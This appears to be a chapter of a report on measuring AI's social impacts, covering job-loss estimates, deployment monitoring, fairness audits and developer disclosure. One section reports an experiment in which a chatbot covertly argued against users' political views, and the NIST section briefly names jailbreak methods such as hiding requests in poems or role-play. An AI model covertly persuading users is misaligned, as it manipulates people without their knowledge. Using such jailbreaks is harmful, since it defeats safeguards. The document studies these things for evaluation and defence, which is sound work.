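| A busier emergency department | Arrivals with minor complaints | Earlier years, and a similar hospital without a chatbot |
| Callers with little English give up | Share of calls abandoned, by language | The phone line before launch |
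| Worse jobs for nurses | Hours, sick leave and resignations | Nurses in other departments |
| Less trust in the hospital's advice | Survey of local residents | The same survey before launch |

NIST's Playbook suggests comparing a system's performance before and after deployment, but that comparison alone can mislead when measuring effects on society. Suppose a hospital's monthly arrivals with minor complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,100 after it launches a chatbot, while arrivals at a similar hospital without one rise from 800 to 840, or 5%. The first hospital would probably have reached 1,050 anyway, so the chatbot accounts for about 50 of the 100 extra arrivals. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both hospitals would have followed the same trend without the chatbot, which is more believable if they did so in earlier years. The hospital also has to collect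 some baselines before launch, such as surveys of people's opinions, because it can't collect them afterward.

The hospital should consult affected people before it settles on the indicators. An interpreter might know that many callers ask their children to talk to the hospital for them, which call records would not show. The Playbook also recommends involving people when an organisation changes or retires a system, and checking whether its feedback channels work. A simple check is to record every concern alongside the hospital's response. If 40 people raised concerns and the plan stayed the same, someone should ask why. Consultation can also burden the people consulted. Solaiman and colleagues warn that studying who was harmed can require very personal information, so the hospital should ask only for what it will use.

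The last part of the assessment lists what the hospital won't measure and why. It might include the data labellers' working conditions, which the vendor won't disclose, and any effect on patients' willingness to look after minor illnesses themselves, which could take years to appear. The list is more useful if it names someone who could measure each item, such as a regulator or a university.

### What each kind of evidence can show

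**Usage logs** show how often people use a system in a certain way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If each user has 50 conversations a month, a 0.5% share could mean that up to a quarter of users discuss the election that month. Logs don't show what people did afterwards or what they asked other companies' chatbots.

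**Surveys** can measure trust, satisfaction and other things that logs don't record, but the results depend on the wording. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI by the Census Bureau's measure. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, so earlier figures aren't directly comparable. The measure also counts every establishment equally, whether it has three employees or 3,000. Surveys are weaker evidence of effects because respondents can misjudge them, as METR found when programmers misjudged their own speed.

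**Incident databases** collect reports of harm involving AI. They show that a kind of harm is possible and often how it happened, which makes them useful for listing plausible effects. But many incidents go unreported and nobody knows how many uses went well, so the databases can't show how common each kind of harm is. If reports double while use triples, AI may have become safer, or people may have become less inclined to report incidents.

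**Energy accounting** estimates a system's footprint from physical quantities:

emissions = electricity used by the computers × data centre overhead × emissions per unit of electricity

For example, if a chatbot's computers use 0.5 watt-hours per reply, and their data centre draws 1.2 watt-hours for every watt-hour that reaches them, 200,000 replies a year would use 120 kilowatt-hours. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that would produce 48 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

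This figure leaves out training. If training used 20 gigawatt-hours and the vendor spreads that over a forecast 100 billion replies, it adds 0.2 watt-hours to each reply, for a total of 0.8. If the forecast is 10 billion replies, it adds 2 watt-hours, for a total of 2.6. The vendor can therefore change the result more than threefold by changing its forecast. Solaiman and colleagues add that a full account would include the manufacture of the hardware and other indirect emissions. Even a complete footprint doesn't measure the damage, which also depends on location, since a data centre's water use matters more in a dry region.

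**Experiments** give the best evidence of causation, but those that randomise individuals can miss the effects that one person's treatment has on others. In a trial, an AI tool that writes better job applications might help the people who get it win interviews. If every applicant had the tool, much of that benefit would disappear because there would be no more jobs than before.

**Comparisons across places or times** can include such effects because they cover whole firms, regions or countries. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses evidence from 41 countries to study firms that adopt AI. It separates a productivity effect on the whole firm from changes in the tasks of particular kinds of worker. A firm might need fewer clerks per order but still employ more people if orders grow. The weakness of such comparisons is that early adopters of AI, whether firms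 or places, may differ from the others in many ways.

### Layoffs blamed on AI and jobs that never appeared

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs announced from May 2023 to October 2026 for which companies named AI as a reason, Lichtenberg reports. The count omits hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave. But it may include jobs that companies would have cut anyway, since investors may prefer AI to falling sales as an explanation.

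Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which runs a similar count, are a reason for caution:

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | About 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The May and October counts come from Lichtenberg, and the November count from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on Challenger's data. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the totals for all announced cuts in October and November. AI's effect on the need for workers can't have fallen by 97% in five months and then grown sixteenfold in one. The count depends heavily on when large employers announce cuts and how they explain them. Some plans also take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to use automation to cut its supply chain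 staff by 20% to 30% by 2030.

The effect of AI on employment is a different quantity:

effect = employment with AI − employment there would have been without AI

Economists estimate the second term because nobody can observe it. In June, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI. Sina's *高盛研究发现* (2026) reports that by August Goldman's estimate was about 16,000 a month over the previous year, along with a rise of 0.1 percentage points in unemployment. Employers attributed about 13,000 announced cuts a month to AI from January to November. The similarity of these figures doesn't confirm either one, because Goldman's estimate subtracts jobs that AI adds, while the employers' figure counts only cuts.

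Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the broader construction trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff figure is a count of announcements and the construction figure is measured against an assumed trend. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished.

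*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare workers in occupations highly exposed to AI (those it could affect a lot) with workers in less exposed ones. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It came mainly from reduced hiring, which a count of layoffs would miss.

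A gap like this doesn't measure how many jobs AI has eliminated. If 100,000 young people work in exposed occupations and 100,000 in others, and 10,000 move from the first group to the second, the gap is 1 − 90/110, or 18%, although total employment hasn't changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, persisted when they left out technology firms, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, all of which supports an AI effect. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

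Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no comparable damage in unemployment figures. They used a US government household survey to compare summer 2026 with the previous four years. They chose summer because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change this.

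Both results could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop widens the Stanford gap without being unemployed. The survey also covers few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a small rise in their unemployment. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that the pandemic makes it hard to choose a normal year for comparison. Overall, there is decent evidence that young people are finding fewer jobs in exposed occupations, weaker evidence that AI is the main cause, and little basis for quoting any precise number of jobs lost.

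### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers who study AI and political opinion can run experiments, which labour economists mostly can't. They usually pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. These experiments measure how persuasive the conversations are, but not how often people would have them outside the study.

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and each person in one of them also had a single,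 openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, a third of its users had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for all three groups. Still, 40% of the covert group never encountered basic income.

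Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If each person who heard it had changed as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The observed effect was 0.034, which implies a change of about 0.07 among those who heard the argument. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

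The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the 21-point change immediately after the open conversation, and it would probably shrink over time. In a related test on the same platform, a chatbot's effect on opinions about social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations within three weeks.

Other features of the study could make covert persuasion look stronger than it would be in practice. The researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm views, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Others could make it look weaker. The researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and only changed its instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

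A change of one point could still matter in a very close vote. If 30% of voters used a chatbot that moved its users by one point in the same direction, the overall result would move by 0.3 points.

### Why one organisation can rarely isolate its own effect

Velez and colleagues could attribute the change to their chatbot because they ran it, decided at random who got the covert version, and surveyed the users afterwards. Few organisations can do all of this for the effects they worry about, and even those that can will usually measure only the effects on their own users.

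Effects on a whole population are often too small to detect. Suppose 5% of people in the hospital's region use its chatbot, and using it lowers their trust in medical advice by 10 percentage points. Average trust in the region then falls by half a percentage point. If about half of residents trust the advice, the hospital would have to survey about 157,000 people before launch and another 157,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. It still couldn't tell its chatbot's effect from that of other chatbots, news stories or longer waiting times.

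Some effects also arise only when many actions combine. If one employer stops hiring new graduates, graduates can apply elsewhere, so the effect on graduate unemployment is tiny. But if every employer stops, they have nowhere else to apply, and the total effect is much larger than the sum of the effects each employer would have had alone.

An organisation can still measure what it contributes. The hospital knows how many nursing hours it has cut, which vacancies it has left unfilled and how many callers the chatbot has sent to the emergency department. One hospital's figures don't establish an effect on society, but a statistical agency could combine them with figures from other hospitals and compare regions.

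### Standard indicators or local ones

Combining figures works only if organisations count the same things in the same way. Solaiman and colleagues want policy bodies to standardise suitable evaluations for each category and coordinate them internationally. Standards would also make it harder for an organisation to pick whichever indicator makes it look best.

The same researchers accept that nobody can fully standardise the evaluation of bias, because its meaning changes over time and between cultures. There is also no universal standard for sensitive content. Many tests treat each country as a single culture, which favours the views of its dominant group. Reuel and colleagues note that no taxonomy of social impacts is widely accepted, and they chose this one partly because others were too detailed, too general or limited to model behaviour.

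In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that benchmarks with a single verdict can present one culture's values as if they were neutral. She instead compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model she tested was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. People who disagree about the right answer can still use that result. But a hospital has to decide which answers it will accept from its chatbot, and knowing whose views the chatbot resembles isn't enough to decide that.

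The case for standards is strongest for physical or accounting quantities, such as electricity, water or hours of paid work. Even these standards have to specify details such as how to allocate the energy used in training. For trust or offensive content, it seems better to standardise what organisations disclose, including their definition and whom they consulted, and let the people affected choose the questions. Solaiman and colleagues' recommendation to give every category equal importance is harder to defend, because a leak of patients' records would matter far more to a hospital than the price of computing. Hospitals in one region could agree to report abandoned calls by language in the same way, and each could add questions that its patients and nurses suggest.

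## Measurement after a system is deployed

A hospital learns little from counting abandoned calls unless it keeps counting after the chatbot launches. The hospital also has to keep checking the chatbot's accuracy, because test results go out of date. Drift is any change in a system, its users or its surroundings after testing that makes earlier measurements a poor guide to current performance.

### Why a passed test expires

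Drift has four common causes:

- **The cases change.** The triage tool's precision is 30% when 5% of patients need intensive care. In a quiet summer when only 3% do, it falls to 20%, even if the tool's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same.
- **The provider changes the model.** A vendor may retrain, replace or reconfigure a chatbot and keep selling it under the same name.
- **The market moves.** A model that values homes gets worse without any change to its software if prices rise faster in some streets than in others.
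- **Decisions change the data.** Doctors treat flagged patients sooner, so fewer of them end up in intensive care.

The last cause can make a good tool look bad. In the hospital's test, 400 of the 1,350 flagged patients needed intensive care. Suppose that after launch, early treatment keeps 100 of those 400 out of intensive care. Measured precision falls from 30% to 22% and sensitivity from 80% to 75%, although the tool is working as intended. If the vendor retrains the tool on these records, the new version may rate such patients as low risk and stop flagging them. To avoid this, the hospital should record what treatment followed each flag and have clinicians review a sample of flagged patients who recovered.

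### A monitoring loop

For the chatbot, the hospital could repeat six steps every week:

1. **Log the cases.** Software stores each conversation with its date, language, model version and settings.
2. **Obtain true outcomes.** Doctors grade a random 200 of the week's conversations.
3. **Compute the metric.** Here it is the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommended the right level of care.
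4. **Compare it with a limit.** The hospital set the limit before launch.
5. **Investigate** any result below the limit.
6. **Correct or withdraw.** The hospital fixes the cause, restricts the chatbot to simpler questions, or sends all calls to nurses until the chatbot passes a new test.

At three minutes per conversation, grading takes doctors ten hours a week.

Many organisations have trouble with these steps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops NIST held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Participants lacked good data on true outcomes and asked how to set baselines and limits. Some said it was unclear what to do once a monitor detected an anomaly. The hospital should therefore decide before launch who investigates an alarm and who can switch the chatbot off. Monitoring also misses whatever the organisation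 doesn't log, such as staff asking a chatbot work questions on their own phones.

The hospital should first check whether the measurement has changed, since a new doctor may be grading more strictly. It should then check whether the model or the mix of questions has changed. Suppose the chatbot gets 90% of simple questions right and 65% of complex ones. If 80% of questions are simple, its overall accuracy is 85%. If the simple share falls to 60%, overall accuracy falls to 80%, even though the chatbot is no worse at either kind. It would then help to send complex questions to nurses, but not to go back to last month's model.

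### How quickly an alarm detects a fall

Suppose the chatbot's normal accuracy is 85%. With 200 graded conversations a week, the standard error of the weekly accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points. An alarm set two standard errors below normal goes off when measured accuracy falls below about 80%.

If true accuracy falls to 80%, the weekly result will be above the limit about as often as below it, so the hospital has slightly less than an even chance of noticing the drop in any one week. Pooling four weeks of results would halve the standard error and raise the limit to about 82.5%.

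| True accuracy | Alarm in one week | At least one alarm in four weekly checks | Alarm when four weeks are pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (no fall) | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| 82% | 20% | 59% | 62% |
| 80% | 46% | 91% | 96% |
| 75% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Weekly checks detect a collapse sooner but produce about one false alarm a year. Pooling is slightly better at detecting small falls and produces fewer false alarms, but the hospital has to wait a month for each result. The hospital could reasonably run both.

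Neither check reliably detects a decline that affects only a small group. If 20 of the 200 conversations involve patients with limited English, a limit two standard errors below 85% for that group would be 69%. A fall from 85% to 65% for these patients would lower the overall figure by only two points. The hospital should grade extra conversations from this group, and weight the group by its share of all conversations when calculating the overall figure.

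### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Doctors can grade a conversation the same week, but a lender may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. If the lender updates its credit model in January, it won't have complete results for that month's loans until the following January.

Comparing loans of the same age gives an earlier warning. If 10 of last year's 1,000 borrowers defaulted within three months, and 25 of this year's 1,000 did, the lender should investigate. It can also monitor the model's inputs, such as the share of applications with no stated income, which it knows immediately. However, inputs can change without harming accuracy, and the model can become less accurate even when its inputs look normal.

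Some outcomes are never observed once a system is in use. The employer with the shortlisting tool interviewed every applicant to test it, but in normal use interviews only the 700 people on the shortlist. The employer learns that 560 of them (80%) are qualified, but not how many of the 1,300 rejected applicants are. If the tool became stricter and rejected hundreds more qualified applicants, precision might even rise.

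The employer can fill this gap by interviewing a random 100 of the 1,300 rejected applicants. If 11 are qualified, the tool missed an estimated 143 qualified people in total. Its estimated sensitivity is then 560 / (560 + 143), or 80%, with a range of about 72% to 90%. A lender could also approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject, but some of these borrowers would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender. Random approvals are therefore easier to justify for small loans than for mortgages.

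### Fairness audits of models that providers can change

An organisation that uses a language model through its provider may not know when the model has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long a fairness audit of such a model remains accurate. Models from five providers, playing a venture capital investor, read a pitch for a start-up, decided whether to invest, and chose an amount. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

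Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier a year later. It favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations, or about €17,000 per founder, in the first audit and by 0.37, or about €13,000, a year later. A joint test of nine effects, covering gender, origin and university, showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single change was significant under the study's stricter test, which allowed for differences between individual names and for multiple comparisons.

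The newer models differed more clearly from those they replaced. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

Facchini also read the providers' documentation and contracts. The notice they promised before retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice but gave three for the models in the study. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for one model with a newer one, and announced the switch in its changelog.

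The study provides moderate evidence that GPT-4.1 itself changed. Facchini didn't record which model answered in 2025, and ran too few repeats to measure ordinary variation between runs. Over five weeks, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, a bigger change than GPT-4.1's in a year. The direction of the bias was much more stable, since all 16 runs of the main test favoured elite founders. An old audit could therefore still show a fund that the bias exists, but its estimate of the bias's size would be unreliable.

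Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the provider announces a change. An organisation should also run its audit several times at the start to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Organisations that run an open-weight model on their own computers have less of this problem, because they decide when to replace it.

### Fairness drift in a housing market

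Fairness can also change while a system's outputs stay the same. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property assessment in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county estimates each home's value to set its property tax and updates the estimates every three years. It had long valued cheap homes too highly relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax.

Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000. The first owner pays tax on 120% of the home's price and the second on 100%. Over the next three years, the cheap home's price rises to $150,000 and the expensive one's to $500,000. The county's values haven't changed, but both are now 80% of the price, so the unfairness has disappeared. If the cheap home's price kept rising faster, its owner would pay too little relative to the other owner.

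The county introduced a machine learning model in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu compared assessments with sale prices, using 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022 for the main analysis of Chicago. The measure of unfairness was the slope of the following relationship within each township:

log(assessed value / sale price) = constant + slope × log(sale price)

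A slope of zero means that the county assesses cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their sale prices. Chicago's slope was about −0.43 before the new model, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had an assessment about 26% lower relative to its price. Liu compared changes in each region's slope with those in the other regions over the same period.

| Region and year | Estimated effect of the new model on the slope |
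|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | +0.22 |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | +0.03 to +0.05, indistinguishable from zero |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | +0.01, indistinguishable from zero |

The model removed about half of the unfairness in Chicago, but the estimate is uncertain because there were only three regions to compare (p = 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification). Assessments in the northern suburbs were already more accurate, so there was less to correct.

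Assessments in the southern suburbs had been as unfair as Chicago's, with a slope of −0.46 in 2017. From 2017 to 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of the suburbs' neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. By 2020 the slope was −0.38, although the county's 2017 values were still in force. By 2022, cheap neighbourhoods as a whole were no longer assessed at a higher share of their prices than expensive ones, but unequal treatment within neighbourhoods remained.

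The new model therefore had less to correct when it came into use in 2023. The boom in cheap neighbourhoods also stalled that year. The model had learned from sales during the boom, and it set values too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, where prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, the same model set values too low.

The model would have looked good to an evaluator who studied only Chicago, but might have seemed useless to one who studied only the southern suburbs. Liu can't fully separate the model's effect from that of other changes the county made at the same time, including an extra adjustment in 2021 meant to make assessments fairer. Part of the slope also comes from the method, because a home that happens to sell cheaply looks over-assessed even if its valuation was right.

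Liu suggests auditing when prices in different segments diverge, rather than on fixed dates, but hasn't tested whether this works better. The county could calculate the slope from sales records every quarter at little cost, and keep a fixed audit date in case the trigger fails.

### Complaints, appeals and incident reports

Complaints can reveal problems that the hospital never thought to measure, but the number of complaints depends on more than the number of errors:

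complaints = errors × share of errors people notice × share of noticed errors they report

The number of complaints about a system depends on how many errors users notice and report, as well as how many the system makes. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives 100 wrong answers to fluent English speakers and 100 to an equally large group with limited English. The fluent speakers notice 50% of the errors and report 20% of those, so they make 10 complaints. The other group notices 30% and reports 10% of those, so it makes three. Someone looking only at complaints would wrongly conclude that the chatbot serves fluent speakers worse. Complaints may also rise even as the chatbot improves if the hospital makes its complaint form easier to use.

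Rao and colleagues describe workshops whose participants expected only unhappy people to answer automatic surveys. The participants also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that organisations have little incentive to report their own incidents. A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may go unreported because no single person can see it.

Appeals have similar biases. Liu cites research showing that lower-income and Hispanic homeowners are the least likely to appeal against their property tax. People are also more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so if 30 of 60 appeals succeed, that doesn't mean half of all decisions are wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, an organisation should also apply the same review to a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

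The hospital can use its weekly grading to find out what share of errors lead to complaints. At 85% accuracy, doctors find about 30 wrong answers in 200 conversations. If one of those 30 led to a complaint, about 3% of the errors were reported. After several months, the hospital could compare this rate between groups of patients. A low rate for patients with limited English would be a reason to offer the complaint form in more languages.

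NIST is working on more consistent ways to handle serious incidents. Its November 2026 report, IR 8621, summarises a workshop with more than 400 participants. According to NIST, the report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists future work on collecting evidence, sharing information and dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

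*AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, describes two planned projects. One would update cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI, and the other would recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that threaten national security or public safety. Dangerous medical advice might count as such a threat, but a small, persistent gap in shortlisting rates probably wouldn't, so organisations will still need to monitor that themselves.

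### NIST's mathematical argument for continuous monitoring

In June 2026, NIST announced that a mathematical proof supports a move from one-off security checks to continuous monitoring and updates. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, and concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The proof has three steps:

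1. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so some of them can come only from programs longer than n bits.
2. Suppose an automatic checker could verify this fact about one forbidden prompt. A program could then try every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
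3. Apart from a fixed amount of code, the program needs only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the fact it has just verified.

There are facts about forbidden prompts that no checker can verify. Vassilev concludes that any fixed set of guardrails will let some prompts through.

That conclusion goes further than the proof, which doesn't show that every possible guardrail fails. The proof concerns whether we can verify how long a program must be to output a given prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing this. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, and so would one that accepted only a short list of harmless questions. Practical experience with systems that accept free text supports the conclusion better. Vassilev describes attackers who hide a request in a poem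 or role-play, or approach it gradually over a conversation, and cites tests in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded.

The proof also doesn't show how to find an attack, how common successful attacks are or how often an organisation should look for them. It doesn't cover drift in accuracy or fairness either. A sepsis model that uses only vital signs and laboratory results takes no prompts, but the hospital still needs to monitor it because patients and treatments change.

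NIST's practical advice is sound even if the theorem proves less than the announcement suggests. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev aims to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The hospital could rerun all known attacks on its chatbot after every model update and pay red teamers to look for new ones between updates. It should also give the chatbot access to patients' records only when the chatbot needs them, so that a successful attack exposes less.

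## What organisations measure and publish in practice

What gets measured depends largely on who has access to the system and whether they have a reason to measure it. A hospital, for example, can test a vendor's chatbot against known attacks because it only has to type them in. But it can't find out how much electricity the vendor's computers use, or who labelled the training data, unless the vendor tells it.

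### Who does the work

The product team at the company that builds an AI system usually runs most of the tests, because it needs the results to improve the system. A separate internal team may review the work before release, and outsiders may test the system or check the company's procedures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) divides these outsiders into external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors, whom it doesn't. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can be third-party auditors. A hired auditor can often see more of the system than a journalist, who may have only the public version. But the contract limits what a hired auditor covers, while a journalist can investigate any question.

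Internal reviewers can see the most, but outsiders have little reason to trust them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, say this is partly because organisations carry out internal audits in different ways and rarely share the results. They also report that many developers regard documentation as slow and optional. An outside auditor may later find no record of how the team selected or cleaned its data.

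Most of the hospital staff who evaluate the chatbot also have other jobs. Purchasing staff read the vendor's documents, the IT department checks security, and the quality department compares the chatbot's advice with the doctors' advice. They may never have evaluated a language model before, so they may be tempted to rely on the vendor's test report.

### What a buyer can't measure alone

| Question | What the hospital can do alone | What it needs from the vendor |
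|---|---|---|
| Is the advice right? | Grade answers to its own questions | Permission to test |
| Does advice differ between groups? | Send matched questions | Training data and settings, to find the cause |
| Did test questions leak into training? | Compare results on old and newly written questions | A searchable record of the training data |
| Has the model changed? | Repeat the same questions regularly | Version numbers and notice of changes |
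| How much energy does a reply use? | Make a rough guess | Electricity and data centre figures |
| How did the vendor treat its data labellers? | Almost nothing | Suppliers' names, pay and working conditions |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning the ability to send a system questions and see its answers. The vendor doesn't have to reveal its code, and auditors can use the same test on different kinds of model. But black-box access can't show whether the developer followed good practice, and it may not provide the evidence needed for a legal claim.

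They also treat an audit as a statistical test in which one side bears the burden of proof. Suppose a hospital will accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points between fluent English speakers and patients with limited English, and it measures a gap of 3 points, with an interval from −2 to 8. If the hospital presumes that the chatbot is acceptable until a test proves otherwise, the chatbot passes. If it presumes the opposite, the vendor has to show that the gap is below 5 points, and the chatbot fails because the interval extends to 8. The hospital should choose between these rules before the test, and the second is safer when the vendor holds most of the evidence.

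The vendor can't measure everything either, because only the hospital has records of whether patients followed the advice or arrived at the emergency department two days later. A contract could have the hospital share summary outcomes in return for version numbers, conversation logs and notice of changes. Without such terms, a buyer can end up like Barcelona Activa, whose auditors couldn't find out how its search platform ranked candidates.

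The vendor may also have built its chatbot on another company's general-purpose model. The vendor then can't answer some of the hospital's questions itself, and both the vendor and the hospital depend on what that company has published.

### What developers publish about social impact

Reuel and colleagues studied 186 reports that developers published when they released general-purpose models. They also collected 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from both. The searches ran from July to October 2025. The team scored how much detail each report gave on the seven categories of impact that Solaiman and colleagues say an evaluator can examine in a model itself.

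| Score | What the report contains | What a chatbot vendor might write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation | Nothing |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check our model for bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little explanation | "Our model scored 88% on a bias test" |
| 3 | Enough detail to interpret the result | The same result with the questions, procedure and limits of the test |

The rules were slightly different for environmental impact and financial cost. A developer could score 1 by reporting its hardware and training time, because a reader could use these to estimate both.

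First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64. Coverage varied a lot by category:

| Category | Release reports that covered it | Third-party evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

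The researchers' counting method explains part of the gap between the average scores for release reports (0.77) and third-party sources (2.64). They gave a release report zero for every category it left out, and these zeros make up two-thirds of all release scores. They scored third-party sources only in the categories those sources had evaluated. Without the zeros, release reports average about 1.7. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed third-party papers, which favours detailed ones. Developers still gave less detail on the topics they covered, but leaving topics out lowered their average more.

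Independent researchers fill some of these gaps, though not evenly. Half of the third-party evaluations were about sensitive content, and most concerned popular American and Chinese models. None covered data and moderation labour, because outsiders can't see a developer's contracts. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned this labour.

Reuel and colleagues found no statement in any of the 186 reports that a developer had not evaluated something in these seven categories, although they had a rule for handling such statements. The reports therefore lack the list of unmeasured risks that NIST asks for in these categories, and a reader can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or ran it and left out a result it disliked.

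### Falling coverage of bias and energy

Reuel and colleagues give average scores for each quarter. Weighting these by the number of models released gives the following yearly averages:

| Release date | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| January to September 2025 | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

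Environmental reporting fell furthest. The fall in bias reporting is less certain because the average rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, although only 11 models came out then. Some companies that joined the sample over time also never reported much, but individual companies cut back too. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

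They also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies. One company employee said that bias was not a priority and that "given the current political climate", the company downplayed it. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Ten people recruited through professional contacts can't represent the industry, but their accounts are consistent with the falling scores.

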